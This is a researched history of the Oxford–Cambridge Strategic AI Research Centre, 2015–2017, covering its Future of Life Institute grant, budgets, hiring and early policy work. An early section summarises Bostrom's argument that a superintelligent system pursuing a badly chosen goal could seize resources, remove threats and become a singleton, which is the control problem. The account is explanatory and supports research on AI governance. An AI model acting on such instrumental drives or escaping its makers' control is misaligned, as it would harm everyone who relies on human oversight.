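# The Strategic AI Research Centre at Oxford and Cambridge, 2015–2017

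## The institutes, the funder and the question in early 2015

The Strategic AI Research Centre (SAIRC) was a joint venture of Oxford and Cambridge for research on the long-term strategy and policy of artificial intelligence (AI). Two small institutes ran it: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which held the money, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young non-profit in Boston, funded it with a $1.5 million grant awarded in July 2015. The subject, then called AI strategy, concerns how governments, companies and researchers behave as advanced AI develops, and how incentives and policies could change their behaviour, rather than how engineers can build safe systems. From about 2017 much of this work was called AI governance, a field that now has think tanks in many countries. How much the grant contributed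 to this growth depends in part on what already existed in early 2015.

### FHI and CSER before the grant

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, a futurist and philanthropist, for an initial term of three years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the staff, three salaried researchers besides the director, spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement. Another early interest was existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out prematurely or permanently loses its long-term potential. A war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

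AI became a priority at FHI around 2010. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk the year before, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind gave a talk. FHI then hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on AI safety.

The best picture of the institute's size comes from *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), an interview that Beckstead wrote up for prospective donors. Both men worked at FHI, so these are insiders' figures. FHI had an annual budget of about £700,000 and 12 staff, nine of them researchers. More than 80% of its income came from two large projects, one due to end in August 2015 and the other in April 2016, and no funding was certain after that. Reserves stood at about £100,000. A year of one researcher's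 time cost £55,000 for salary, office and bare essentials, or £77,000 with travel, workshops and support staff. Bostrom and Dewey could give almost all their time to what they thought most important, while the other researchers faced fairly substantial constraints from their funders. One of the larger projects of those years, with the reinsurance company Amlin, was about whether insurers who all relied on the same catastrophe models might fail together.

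CSER was younger and existed mostly as a plan for its first two years. Its founders were Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They launched it publicly in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding, as its acting manager explained in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* (2013). Price approached FHI soon after the launch. In January 2013 the two groups applied together to the European Research Council for a five-year programme on "A New Science of Existential Risk", with Bostrom, Price, Rees and the economist Partha Dasgupta as its leaders. The bid passed two rounds but failed in the last. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge therefore wanted to work together about two years before FLI's funding, although their first proposal covered existential risk in general.

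Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh connected the two institutes. A geneticist by training, he had joined FHI in 2011 and become its senior academic manager, running the office, raising money and keeping administrative work away from Bostrom. He began to build up CSER in a fraction of his time. By April 2014 he was moving to four days a week in Cambridge and one at FHI, and CSER's staff profile, *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, lists him as its founding executive director. At that point CSER was funded by £60,000 of seed money from Tallinn and a further £24,000, and had no research programme. Its fundraising then improved. CSER (2015) advertised for up to four postdoctoral researchers on 22 March 2015, in what Ó hÉigeartaigh described as its first round of recruitment. The projects it had ready covered the ethics of extreme technological risk, horizon-scanning and responsible innovation, and none was specifically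 about AI. At the start of 2015, FHI had a decade of work behind it and about a dozen staff, while CSER had a director and famous founders but no research team.

### Superintelligence and the control problem

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) became a bestseller. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, is a useful summary of the case for concern about AI and includes the doubts about it. GiveWell was not neutral, since its grant-making project, Open Philanthropy, became a co-funder of FLI's programme.

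Bostrom's argument starts from a machine that matches people at most intellectual work. Better software or more computing power could then carry it far beyond them. Bostrom thought a fast or medium-paced rise more likely than a slow one, though he did not rule out a slow one. The first system to make the jump might gain such a lead that it could form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. What happened next would depend on the system's final goal. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and he thought it technically much easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one that aims at human welfare. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals will often have reason to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources and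 removing threats. Bostrom gives the example of a factory system that pursues exactly the badly chosen goal its makers gave it, to make as many paperclips as possible, and converts first the Earth and then growing parts of the universe into paperclips.

The control problem is how to make a very capable system do what its makers intend. In 2015 it was far from obvious that anyone needed to solve it soon. In 2008–09 a panel of the main American association of AI researchers had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, though its members did want more research on how to keep complex systems predictable. GiveWell listed further doubts. Losing control in the way Bostrom described would require a system that both reasons across a very wide range of subjects and acts on its conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, thought that systems which only analyse and advise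 might well come first and change the whole situation. Progress might also be gradual, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

GiveWell nevertheless favoured preparing. Its staff had asked senior computer scientists for the case against and read the critics gathered by the website Edge.org, and found the arguments largely unconvincing. Many of the critics were attacking a claim about conscious machines with negative emotions, which Bostrom had not made. The doubts about how fast AI will advance seem harder to dismiss, and they matter for strategy as much as for engineering. If the advance is slow, several developers will stay close together and governments will have time to react, but if it is fast, much depends on who gets there first and how careful they are.

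### What a technical solution leaves open

Suppose somebody solves the control problem and publishes a method that makes a superintelligent system do what its makers intend, but the method adds a year of testing. One company adopts it. A rival some months behind expects the winner to take the entire market, so it skips the tests and finishes first. An agreement between the two companies, a law enforced by inspectors, or perhaps less knowledge of each other's progress might have prevented this. Choosing among such remedies is a problem for economists, lawyers and political scientists as well as programmers. Sandberg writes that FHI became increasingly convinced that even if someone solved AI safety technically, getting people to develop and deploy AI safely was an entirely separate set of problems.

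The vocabulary was still unsettled. Dewey (2015), in *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem*, divided the subject into technical foresight, strategy and system design. Foresight meant working out what properties superintelligent machines could have, and system design meant engineering reliable or contained machines. Strategy meant finding what society as a whole should do to reduce the risk of losing control, and Dewey wrote that the answer was "not yet clear". He placed strategy inside the control problem, so it dealt with accidents.

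That leaves out people who control an AI system perfectly and use it to do harm. GiveWell discussed this possibility under a separate heading. Governments might use AI for surveillance and social control, and a country that expected a rival to automate its military planning might act rashly beforehand, which could upset nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. As GiveWell understood it, neither FHI nor the other main group in the field had made such scenarios a major focus.

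### Who was paid to work on it

That other group was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that approached the control problem through mathematics and formal logic. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, estimated how much organisations had spent on reducing existential risk from superintelligent machines. The total for 2014 was $1.75 million, with about $950,000 for technical work and $800,000 for strategy, and FHI and MIRI spent almost all of it. In 2015 the total rose to roughly $3.3 million, but spending on strategy rose only to $930,000.

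Even Farquhar's figure of $800,000 seems high. GiveWell put FHI's whole budget at about $1 million a year, and that also paid for the work on insurance. His figure seems to include a good deal of general thinking about humanity's long-term prospects, which FHI called macrostrategy. But it leaves out policy research on near-term AI, which makes it too low in that respect. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, for example, had done a well-known calculation of how many jobs computers might take over, at a sister programme of FHI. Very few people can have worked full-time on the narrower question of how the world should handle superintelligence. Of FHI's nine researchers, only Bostrom and Dewey could choose their topics almost freely, and Dewey's fellowship, which a single donor funded, was due to run out in the summer of 2015.

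There was little such work elsewhere. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports that its full-time technical research staff grew from one to four, none hired for policy. GiveWell could name only five organisations working on risks from AI, and three of them (CSER, FLI and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence) were too new to have a budget figure. Farquhar adds the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an older strategy group but much smaller than FHI. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) states that a £1 million grant, shared with Cambridge, would make FHI the largest institute in the world for technical and policy research on smarter-than-human AI, which shows how small the field was.

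GiveWell saw some case for the neglect, since the largest risks were probably decades away and people who could see them more clearly might then do all the work that mattered, making early efforts redundant. But it also noted that a research field takes years to build, and it cited a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller in which many AI researchers gave a 10% chance that within ten years machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. GiveWell thought campaigning for new laws would be premature because the risks and the policy options were so poorly understood. A funder who agreed that work should start early, but that it was too soon to campaign for laws, would naturally fund research on strategy.

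### Puerto Rico, the open letter and Musk's pledge

Such a funder appeared in January 2015. FLI was less than a year old, and volunteers ran it under Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. From 2 to 5 January it held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) describes the aim as bringing leading AI builders from companies and universities together with experts in economics, law and ethics to find promising research directions. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised that nobody's remarks would be repeated outside the meeting without permission. Bostrom spoke. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, attended, as did all three founders of DeepMind, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

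Tallinn paid for the conference and CSER helped to organise it, though how much it helped is a little unclear. *The future of artificial intelligence*, published by CRASSH, the Cambridge research centre that housed CSER, lists FLI and CSER as the organisers. A nearly identical text by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) for FLI's website, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, lists only FLI. In any case, the people who would later apply for the money already knew those who would give it. Tallinn was a founder of both CSER and FLI, and Musk was an adviser to CSER. In a survey of research questions from the same period, FLI thanked Bostrom for his "excellent and seminal" book, and Dewey, Sandberg and Ó hÉigeartaigh for their comments.

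After the conference, the signatories of an open letter called for more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". They included the founders of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The letter linked to a longer paper on research priorities, in which loss of control was one concern among many, and GiveWell could not tell how many signatories thought that particular problem worth research. The letter is good evidence that prominent scientists were now willing to support AI safety in public, but much weaker evidence that they agreed with Bostrom.

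On 15 January Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for a worldwide research programme. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes his reason as "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Their letter cannot have been his only reason, since he already had a role at CSER. The sum was nearly six times what Farquhar estimates the whole field spent in 2014. Strategy could not expect an equal share, because CSER (2015) announced on the day of the pledge that most of the money would go to technical research on AI and the rest would be divided among economics, law, ethics and policy.

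## The grant: what was promised and what it paid for

FLI published its call for proposals on 22 January 2015, a week after Musk's pledge. Most of the money was meant for small research projects, but the call also had a category for a research centre. Bostrom applied in that category for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre.

### The competition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to give out about $6 million in the first round, for work lasting up to three years, according to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would pay for a few researchers with a focused question. Centre grants of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million would each set up a new centre, possibly across several institutions, which could pass money on to others. Project applicants could propose almost anything that might make AI more robust or beneficial, from checking software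 to liability law, but centre applicants had to work on AI policy, including forecasting. FLI expected, very roughly, that half the money would go to computer science and a fifth to policy. A fifth of $6 million is $1.2 million, which would hardly fund more than one large centre.

The call set out three tasks for a centre. The first was to map the policies worth studying, which could be global, national or internal to an organisation, compulsory or voluntary, and aimed at software, hardware, projects or people. The second was to choose criteria for judging them, such as whether anyone can check compliance, whether the policy reduces risk and whether it stifles useful technology. The third was to work out which policies did best. FLI expected this to take up most of the effort, because it meant forecasting in detail how AI would develop under each policy. For example, if a national law made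 the owners of very large computing facilities admit inspectors, compliance would be fairly easy to check, since such buildings are hard to hide. But a researcher would also have to forecast whether developers would move abroad or learn to do the same work with less hardware.

*Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016) gives 1 March as the deadline for first proposals, 17 May as the deadline for full ones and 1 July as the date for announcing awards. A centre's first proposal was a summary of 500 to 1,000 words with a draft budget, and the full proposal could run to 20 pages. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), answering applicants' questions in *An International Request for Proposals*, wrote that it would probably give significant feedback on first proposals for centres, but generally not on those for projects. Reviewers had to judge proposals by their expected benefit per dollar. FLI particularly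 wanted work that was too long-term or speculative for the usual science funders.

Musk's money could supply no more than $6 million for this round, and FLI had to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy read the first proposals with help from its adviser Dario Amodei, who also joined the review panel, and concluded that promising ones would go unfunded. It therefore added $1,186,000. In a later review of the grant, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the winning projects had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute, though the panel might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other awards. It did not name the eight, so outsiders cannot tell whether the centre's selection, or part of its budget, depended on Open Philanthropy's contribution.

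Nearly 300 applicants requested $105 million in total, and FLI chose 37. It first put the total awarded at about $7 million, but its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists individual awards that add up to $6,704,830. The centre's $1.5 million was 22% of that sum, and the other 36 awards averaged about $145,000. The next largest was $342,727, for Stuart Russell's work on value alignment at Berkeley. At the lower end, Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported an award of $49,310 for a year's work, which together with $8,700 from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher and a few extras. FLI had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, yet the centre received the top of the range for its category. It was the only centre to win, but FLI's announcement did not say how many applicants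 had proposed one, so it is hard to tell how much competition Bostrom's team faced.

Like Tallinn, Dewey had ties to both FLI and the applicants. He was an FHI researcher, and Open Philanthropy wrote in its later review that he was "highly involved" in helping FLI administer the competition. It did not mention whether he kept away from FHI's application. The proposals still went through a proper review. FLI used 16 reviewers, kept the outside ones anonymous, and described the first-round reviewers as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors. Representatives of Open Philanthropy attended the panel's last meeting in late June and thought its decisions reflected the quality of the proposals, without undue preference for mainstream academics or people already in AI safety. As a co-funder, Open Philanthropy had some stake in a good result, but it was open about its complaints, including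 that there were fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI had led it to expect.

Open Philanthropy was less positive about the six grants for policy and strategy. It looked at them briefly about a year and a half into the projects, and thought it unlikely that it would have wanted to fund them directly. It also thought it somewhat likely that at least some of the projects would have gone ahead without FLI's money. Open Philanthropy did not name the six in its review, but the centre was presumably one of them. It had low confidence in these judgments because it had not studied the projects in depth, so they should probably not count for much against the centre.

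### The argument from nuclear fission

Only a 190-word summary of the winning application seems to be public, on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) page *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The applicants promised to develop policies for governments, industry leaders and others that would reduce the risks of AI and increase its benefits in the longer term. They saw dangers both in "bad actors", such as irresponsible governments, and in the unprecedented capability of the technology. This view is broader than Dewey's idea of strategy, which was about losing control of a system. Some of the full application can be inferred from FLI's page about the grant, *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), which lists research areas the applicants had named. These included races between developers, the ways in which AI development could fail, the best moments to intervene,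 and the difference between a singleton and a multipolar world, where several powers remain.

The applicants argued for starting early because policy on powerful technologies has often come after their use, creating catastrophic risks, as with nuclear fission. They added that safety strategies for superintelligence may take decades to implement, so somebody must develop them before broadly superhuman AI becomes feasible.

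The history of fission fits the first step well. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945, and the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature only in 1968. Given that delay, "decades" is a reasonable guess for the second step too. It is less clear that earlier policy research would have made much difference. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to prepare for international control of atomic energy, and they rejected the idea. Bohr lacked a willing government, which a research centre cannot easily supply. The people who planned nuclear controls after the war also knew what inspectors should look for, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make. Nobody in 2015 knew the equivalent for superintelligence. The comparison therefore supports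 an early start much more than it supports any particular policy, and one example cannot show how often policy comes too late.

Tegmark gave a more general reason in FLI's annual report. He wrote that people learned to live with fire largely through mistakes, but that with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI it is better to plan ahead. He presumably meant that a single mistake could do too much harm. His argument does not depend on how well governments handled fission, but planners would have to know enough about a future technology to plan usefully, and in 2015 that was very much in doubt.

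The same doubt applies to the applicants' promise to "formulate, analyze, and test" policies for a technology before anyone had created it. Nobody could apply a rule to superintelligent systems and observe the results, but weaker kinds of test were available. A researcher can build a mathematical model of two companies in a race, add a rule, and see whether either company would still gain by cutting safety work. How far the result holds for real companies depends on the model's assumptions. Officials can play through an imagined crisis, and a few policies could be tried on existing AI. If laboratories broke an agreement to delay publishing a dangerous program today, they would probably not keep one when much more was at stake, although a success today would be weaker evidence about the future. FLI had been more careful in its call, which asked centres to forecast and compare policies but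 did not mention testing them.

Three years later the policies were still not ready. A 2018 passage on Kumar's page describes the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), which had grown out of the centre. Jade Leung, a researcher there, told FLI that the team did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term", because the problem was so uncertain. Much of the work was still framing the issues. Her colleague Allan Dafoe pointed out that nobody had ever witnessed an intelligence explosion, so there were no examples to learn from. The applicants had known this in 2015 too, and by opening the summary with policies "to be enacted by governments" they probably promised more than anyone could deliver in three years.

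### A wider centre under a shorter name

The application called the centre the Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy. By July, FLI's list of awards and the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) both omitted "Policy". In December, Conn's *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (2015) advertised posts at the "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), also from December, used "Strategic AI Research Centre".

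The centre's work did become wider, though the word lost from the title may mean nothing. FLI had invited centres on AI policy, and the applicants' summary does not mention engineering. But on the day of the award, the University of Oxford announced money for "policy and technical research", and Bostrom spoke of bringing computer scientists and mathematicians together with philosophers and policy analysts. Conn advertised three fellowships for the centre: one for AI policy, one for AI strategy and one for a technical researcher who could advance solutions to the control problem. FLI evidently had no objection, since it published the advertisement and later listed a technical paper among the centre's results. It would therefore be a mistake to count the whole $1.5 million as spending on policy research.

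### What $1.5 million could buy

FLI always described the $1.5 million as the amount "recommended". The money sat in a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so FLI advised on grants and the fund made them. Multi-year awards were consecutive one-year grants. After reading each team's annual report, a committee could renew, increase, reduce or end its grant. The $1.5 million was therefore a plan for the three years from 1 September 2015 to 31 August 2018. FLI's own record of the grant, *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), still gives only the recommended amount, and it is uncertain whether the centre received exactly that much.

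The only yearly figures come from the data table behind Farquhar's overview of funding in AI safety. The overview links to the table, and the table's strategy entries add up to the totals he published. The table lists $130,000 for the centre in 2015 and $500,000 in each of the next two years. These figures probably don't come from the centre's accounts. The only source he cites for them is the Oxford Martin School's announcement, which gives a total of £1 million with no breakdown by year. He was writing in February 2017, so his figure for that year was a forecast. He seems to have spread the award evenly over three years and counted about three months of 2015. That is a sensible guess, because Musk's money had to be paid out in equal yearly instalments.

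Farquhar's rough figures show that the centre was a large part of a small field. Its $130,000 accounts for the entire increase in strategy spending that he found in 2015. In 2016 the centre made up a third of the $1.5 million he counted for strategy worldwide.

At the exchange rate of July 2015, $500,000 a year was a little over £320,000 for both universities together. At the rates Ó hÉigeartaigh gave for FHI in 2014, this would pay for about four researchers at £77,000 each, or nearly six on the tightest budget of £55,000. A notice on the website PhilJobs, *Research Fellow (Global Terrorism and Collective Moral Responsibility)*, offered a salary of £30,738 to £32,600 for a post starting in October 2016 in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged. In a job description from early the next year, the University of Oxford (2017) gave the full range for the same grade as £31,076 to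 £38,183. The grant could have covered eight to ten such salaries, but an employer also pays pension contributions, national insurance and rent.

The three advertised fellowships would have cost about £230,000 a year at the higher rate, leaving about £90,000 for Cambridge and everything else. They were still a large addition to an institute that had 11 full-time researchers, according to the NZ Herald. The pound fell sharply after the British referendum of June 2016, so if the later instalments arrived in dollars, each was worth about £385,000, and the increase would have paid for roughly one more post.

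It is not known how Oxford and Cambridge divided the money, and neither university appears to have published its share. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) wrote that the two institutes would "together receive" £1 million, and Oxford's announcement was just as general. FLI's record lists Bostrom as the only principal investigator, and a centre could pass money to its partners through subawards, so Cambridge's share presumably came through Oxford. However, in December 2015 CSER described Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh as leading the centre together.

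## Staff, and how Oxford and Cambridge divided the work

CSER described Ó hÉigeartaigh as co-leader of the SAIRC, but the Future of Humanity Institute called Bostrom "FHI and SAIRC Director" when it announced the centre's first appointments in 2016. Both descriptions may be right, since Bostrom could have been director and shared the decisions with him. Ó hÉigeartaigh cannot have had much time for the job, though, because he was also building up CSER's staff and helping to plan another Cambridge centre. In a summer update from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2016), he apologised to supporters for communicating poorly during "an exceptionally high-workload year".

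FHI divided the SAIRC's research into a technical and a strategic line. Its description survives in a directory entry, femtech.health's *Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre*, apparently copied from FHI's own text, since it mentions "our recent paper with DeepMind". The technical line was about building AI systems that stay safe even when they are highly capable. FHI's examples were its own work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act to gain reward, and the research agendas of Google Brain and MIRI. The strategic line was presumably the policy work that the applicants had promised FLI. Most of the staff were in Oxford, which fits the description's opening words, "FHI houses".

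### The three fellowships

In its announcement on the day of the award, the University of Oxford noted that FHI had openings for computer scientists, machine learning researchers and policy analysts. Five months later, on 8 December 2015, Conn published an advertisement for the SAIRC's three fellowships, with a deadline of 6 January.

The AI fellow was to improve on existing solutions to the control problem. FHI wanted someone with a technical background who knew current research in universities and industry, and it encouraged very strong candidates who had never worked on AI safety to apply if they were willing to switch. The AI policy fellow would assess the social, economic and strategic effects of future technologies and analyse what governments and others could do about them. Candidates for this post might come from economics, political science or risk analysis.

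The AI strategy fellow would study technologies that are possible in theory but not yet fully developed, judge how plausible they are, and work out how they might affect AI. For example, if a new kind of hardware could make computing a thousand times cheaper, the fellow might assess whether anyone could build it within twenty years, and whether cheap computing would bring many more competitors into a race for advanced AI. FHI did not require a particular academic background, presumably because no single discipline prepares people for such questions.

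The same advertisement included a fourth fellowship, on decisions about catastrophic threats under uncertainty. A European Research Council programme called UnPrEDICT funded it, so it was not an SAIRC post.

### Brundage and Leike

By the summer of 2016, FHI had filled two of the three posts (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016). Miles Brundage became Policy Research Fellow while still a doctoral candidate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology at Arizona State University. His first project was to find out how useful mathematical models and computer simulations are for comparing AI policies. He also started work on a scenario planning workshop, in which people with a stake in AI would consider several possible futures and ask which policies would work in all of them.

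Brundage also worked with Bostrom on promises that AI developers could make early on. A company that does not yet know whether it will win a race has a reason to promise that the winner will share the gains, because it may lose. Once it is clearly ahead, it would have to give up a great deal to make the same promise. The difficulty is finding a promise that the company cannot easily break later.

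By the end of the year, Brundage had built a game-theoretic model of openness in AI, met officials at the European Commission and begun organising a joint Oxford-Cambridge workshop for February 2017, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's annual review. In the spring of 2017, he ran a scenario planning workshop and published a career guide for people who wanted to work on AI policy, according to the *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017). He also started a paper on AI safety agreements that outsiders could verify and enforce. These projects fit the application closely, including its promise to test policies, at least in models and exercises.

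Jan Leike, who had written his dissertation on general reinforcement learning under Marcus Hutter, became Machine Learning Research Fellow. In June 2016 he represented the SAIRC at a conference in New York, where he won the prize for best student paper. He held the fellowship for less than a year, since applications had closed in January and he moved to DeepMind before the end of 2016. He remained a research associate of FHI and continued to write papers with its staff. FHI's spring 2017 update lists three interns helping with its machine learning research, but nobody in Leike's old post.

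FLI's grant period had begun on 1 September 2015, so the SAIRC had no fellows of its own for much of its first year. Kumar nevertheless lists three papers from the centre, all dated April 2016: one by Bostrom, one by the philosopher Toby Ord, and one by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues. Bostrom and Armstrong had worked at FHI for years before the grant. Armstrong's post also belonged to the Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, which suggests that another donor paid for at least part of it. The grant may have paid for some of these researchers' time, or FHI may have counted its own work on AI as the SAIRC's. The second explanation seems more likely for Armstrong's paper. In either case, a paper's inclusion on the list is weak evidence that the grant paid for it.

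### The missing strategy fellow

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) probably did not fill the strategy post in 2016. When it announced appointments for the SAIRC, it named only Brundage and Leike. The annual review lists just one other new researcher in FHI's main areas of work, Piers Millett, a specialist in biotechnology policy. It also mentions the philosophers William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, but FHI had recruited them to set up a separate institute. In September 2017 FHI was advertising for a Senior Research Fellow on AI Macrostrategy, a "polymath" who could build simple models of how strategic choices might affect existential risk. The job was more senior than the one advertised in 2015, and the European Research Council funded it. The new advertisement shows that FHI still wanted this kind of generalist and was no longer relying on FLI to pay for one, though it does not prove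 that the earlier search failed.

Carrick Flynn came closest to filling the gap. FHI hired him in 2016 as Research Project Manager. According to FHI's *Carrick Flynn* (2022), he had a law degree from Yale and had worked for public interest organisations in countries including Kenya, Liberia and Timor-Leste. His title sounds administrative, and the annual review mentions him between the new researchers and the new operations staff, but he soon did research. He wrote a paper on the governance of advanced AI with Bostrom and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. He and Dafoe also set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers by the end of 2016.

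This was strategy in the broad sense, but it was about states and institutions, whereas the advertised fellow was to study technologies that did not exist yet, so Flynn was not in effect the strategy fellow. It is unclear who paid him. Kumar's list includes the research group among the SAIRC's projects, and the vacant fellowship would have freed nearly a quarter of the SAIRC's annual budget, based on FHI's full cost for a researcher. FHI may have spent this money on Flynn, but it does not seem to have published how it was spent.

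### Why hiring was hard

FHI also posted the fellowships on a discussion forum for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. A reader questioned a well-known careers guide's claim that the field was short of talent rather than money, because FHI seemed to want people with doctorates and expected too many applications to answer each one. FHI replied that it was "way more talent constrained". It said that British groups working on existential risk had raised something like $10 million from outside the movement, and that recruitment was now the biggest bottleneck. FHI also said it hired people without doctorates for its postdoctoral jobs.

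Later events mostly support the claim that the employer needed hesitant readers to apply, though any employer has a reason to say so. Brundage had no doctorate when he started, one fellowship apparently stayed empty, and DeepMind hired the machine learning fellow within months. DeepMind could presumably pay far more than Oxford. FHI was not short of money, however. In mid-2017 it expected to spend about £1.3 million over the year, nearly twice its 2014 budget, and its existing funds and pledges would last until early 2020 even with three more hires.

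An organisation can receive many applications and still find few suitable people, especially for work that nobody has defined well. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (September 2017), Flynn instead thought the field was held up by research questions that were tangled, poorly defined and extremely hard to resolve, and by organisations that lacked the capacity to take in new researchers and use them. If he was right, FHI needed people who could turn a vague worry about superintelligence into a question that somebody else could answer, and managers to organise the work. Hiring more graduates would not have been enough. This would help explain why the strategy post was the hardest to fill and why a project manager was so useful.

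### Cambridge: eight researchers, few on AI

Hiring went faster in Cambridge. CSER grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016, and expected a couple more. Only one of them, Yang Liu, worked specifically on AI, so this growth did not mean that FLI's grant had built a second team there. Liu studied decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Catherine Rhodes worked on the governance of biotechnology, Julius Weitzdorfer on law and catastrophic risk, Simon Beard on population ethics, Adrian Currie on the culture of science, and Bonnie Wintle on horizon scanning for new dangers. Shahar Avin was classifying the ways a global catastrophe could happen. CSER's next recruit, Tatsuya Amano, was to study environmental risks.

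The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) listed ten current research priorities in its summer update. Two were explicitly about AI: Liu's work with Huw Price, and a working group on milestones in AI development. "Strategy and policy in AI" was on a separate list of additional priorities for the coming year, with the SAIRC and another Cambridge centre as collaborators. So a year into a three-year grant for AI strategy, CSER still described the subject as future work. Some work on it may already have been under way, because Ó hÉigeartaigh and Martin Rees were studying the responsible development of risky technologies in general.

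No public evidence ties a Cambridge post to FLI's grant, and for several posts the evidence suggests other funding. CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, the same month as the SAIRC's grant, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us*. But CSER had advertised for them in March, before the SAIRC's applicants submitted their full proposal. Two more posts were to start in January 2016, each advertised under the title *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. One was for work on evaluating extreme technological risk and the other for work on extreme risk and the culture of science, which match Beard's and Currie's subjects. Both posts belonged to a project called Managing Extreme Technological Risk, which was funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, according to the Centre for the Study of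 Existential Risk's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks*.

The most likely use of FLI's money was a job that CSER kept postponing. In December 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (2015) that CSER would hire a postdoctoral researcher in AI policy in the spring. In an update the following summer, CSER wrote only that it "may also recruit" someone to work on either AI strategy and policy or forecasting milestones in AI, if it could find a suitable candidate. It added that its current grant funding was already committed, so it had perhaps set money aside for the post. CSER's funding as a whole was due to end in September 2018, just after the SAIRC's grant period. That would fit a Cambridge share of the grant, but other three-year grants that began in 2015 would have ended at about the same time.

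*Cambridge Postdoc Job* (2017), an advertisement from February 2017, offers a three-year post in AI policy at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), the new centre that Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to plan. The post was on one of CFI's own projects, "Policy, Responsible Innovation and the Future of AI". CSER may have used some of FLI's grant for workshops, travel or part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's salary. This is a guess, but it would explain how Cambridge could receive money without an identifiable SAIRC researcher.

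Most of CSER's grants did not allow it to hire managers or fundraisers, and Ó hÉigeartaigh described the centre as heavily constrained in these areas. When CSER advertised for an academic project manager, it listed AI safety as one of several topics, including biological and environmental risks. FHI's work on AI strategy benefited considerably from a project manager who could concentrate on it, and CSER had no equivalent.

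### Two workshops in May 2016

The clearest example of joint work in the first year is a four-day workshop called "Policies for Responsible AI Development", which FHI hosted in Oxford with CSER in May 2016. The participants discussed surveillance, how to classify risks, and what international governance could do. They did group brainstorming and analysis exercises, including what FHI called "rapid problem attacks". They also looked for ways funders could reduce existential risk, a topic that goes well beyond AI and suits CSER's wider interests.

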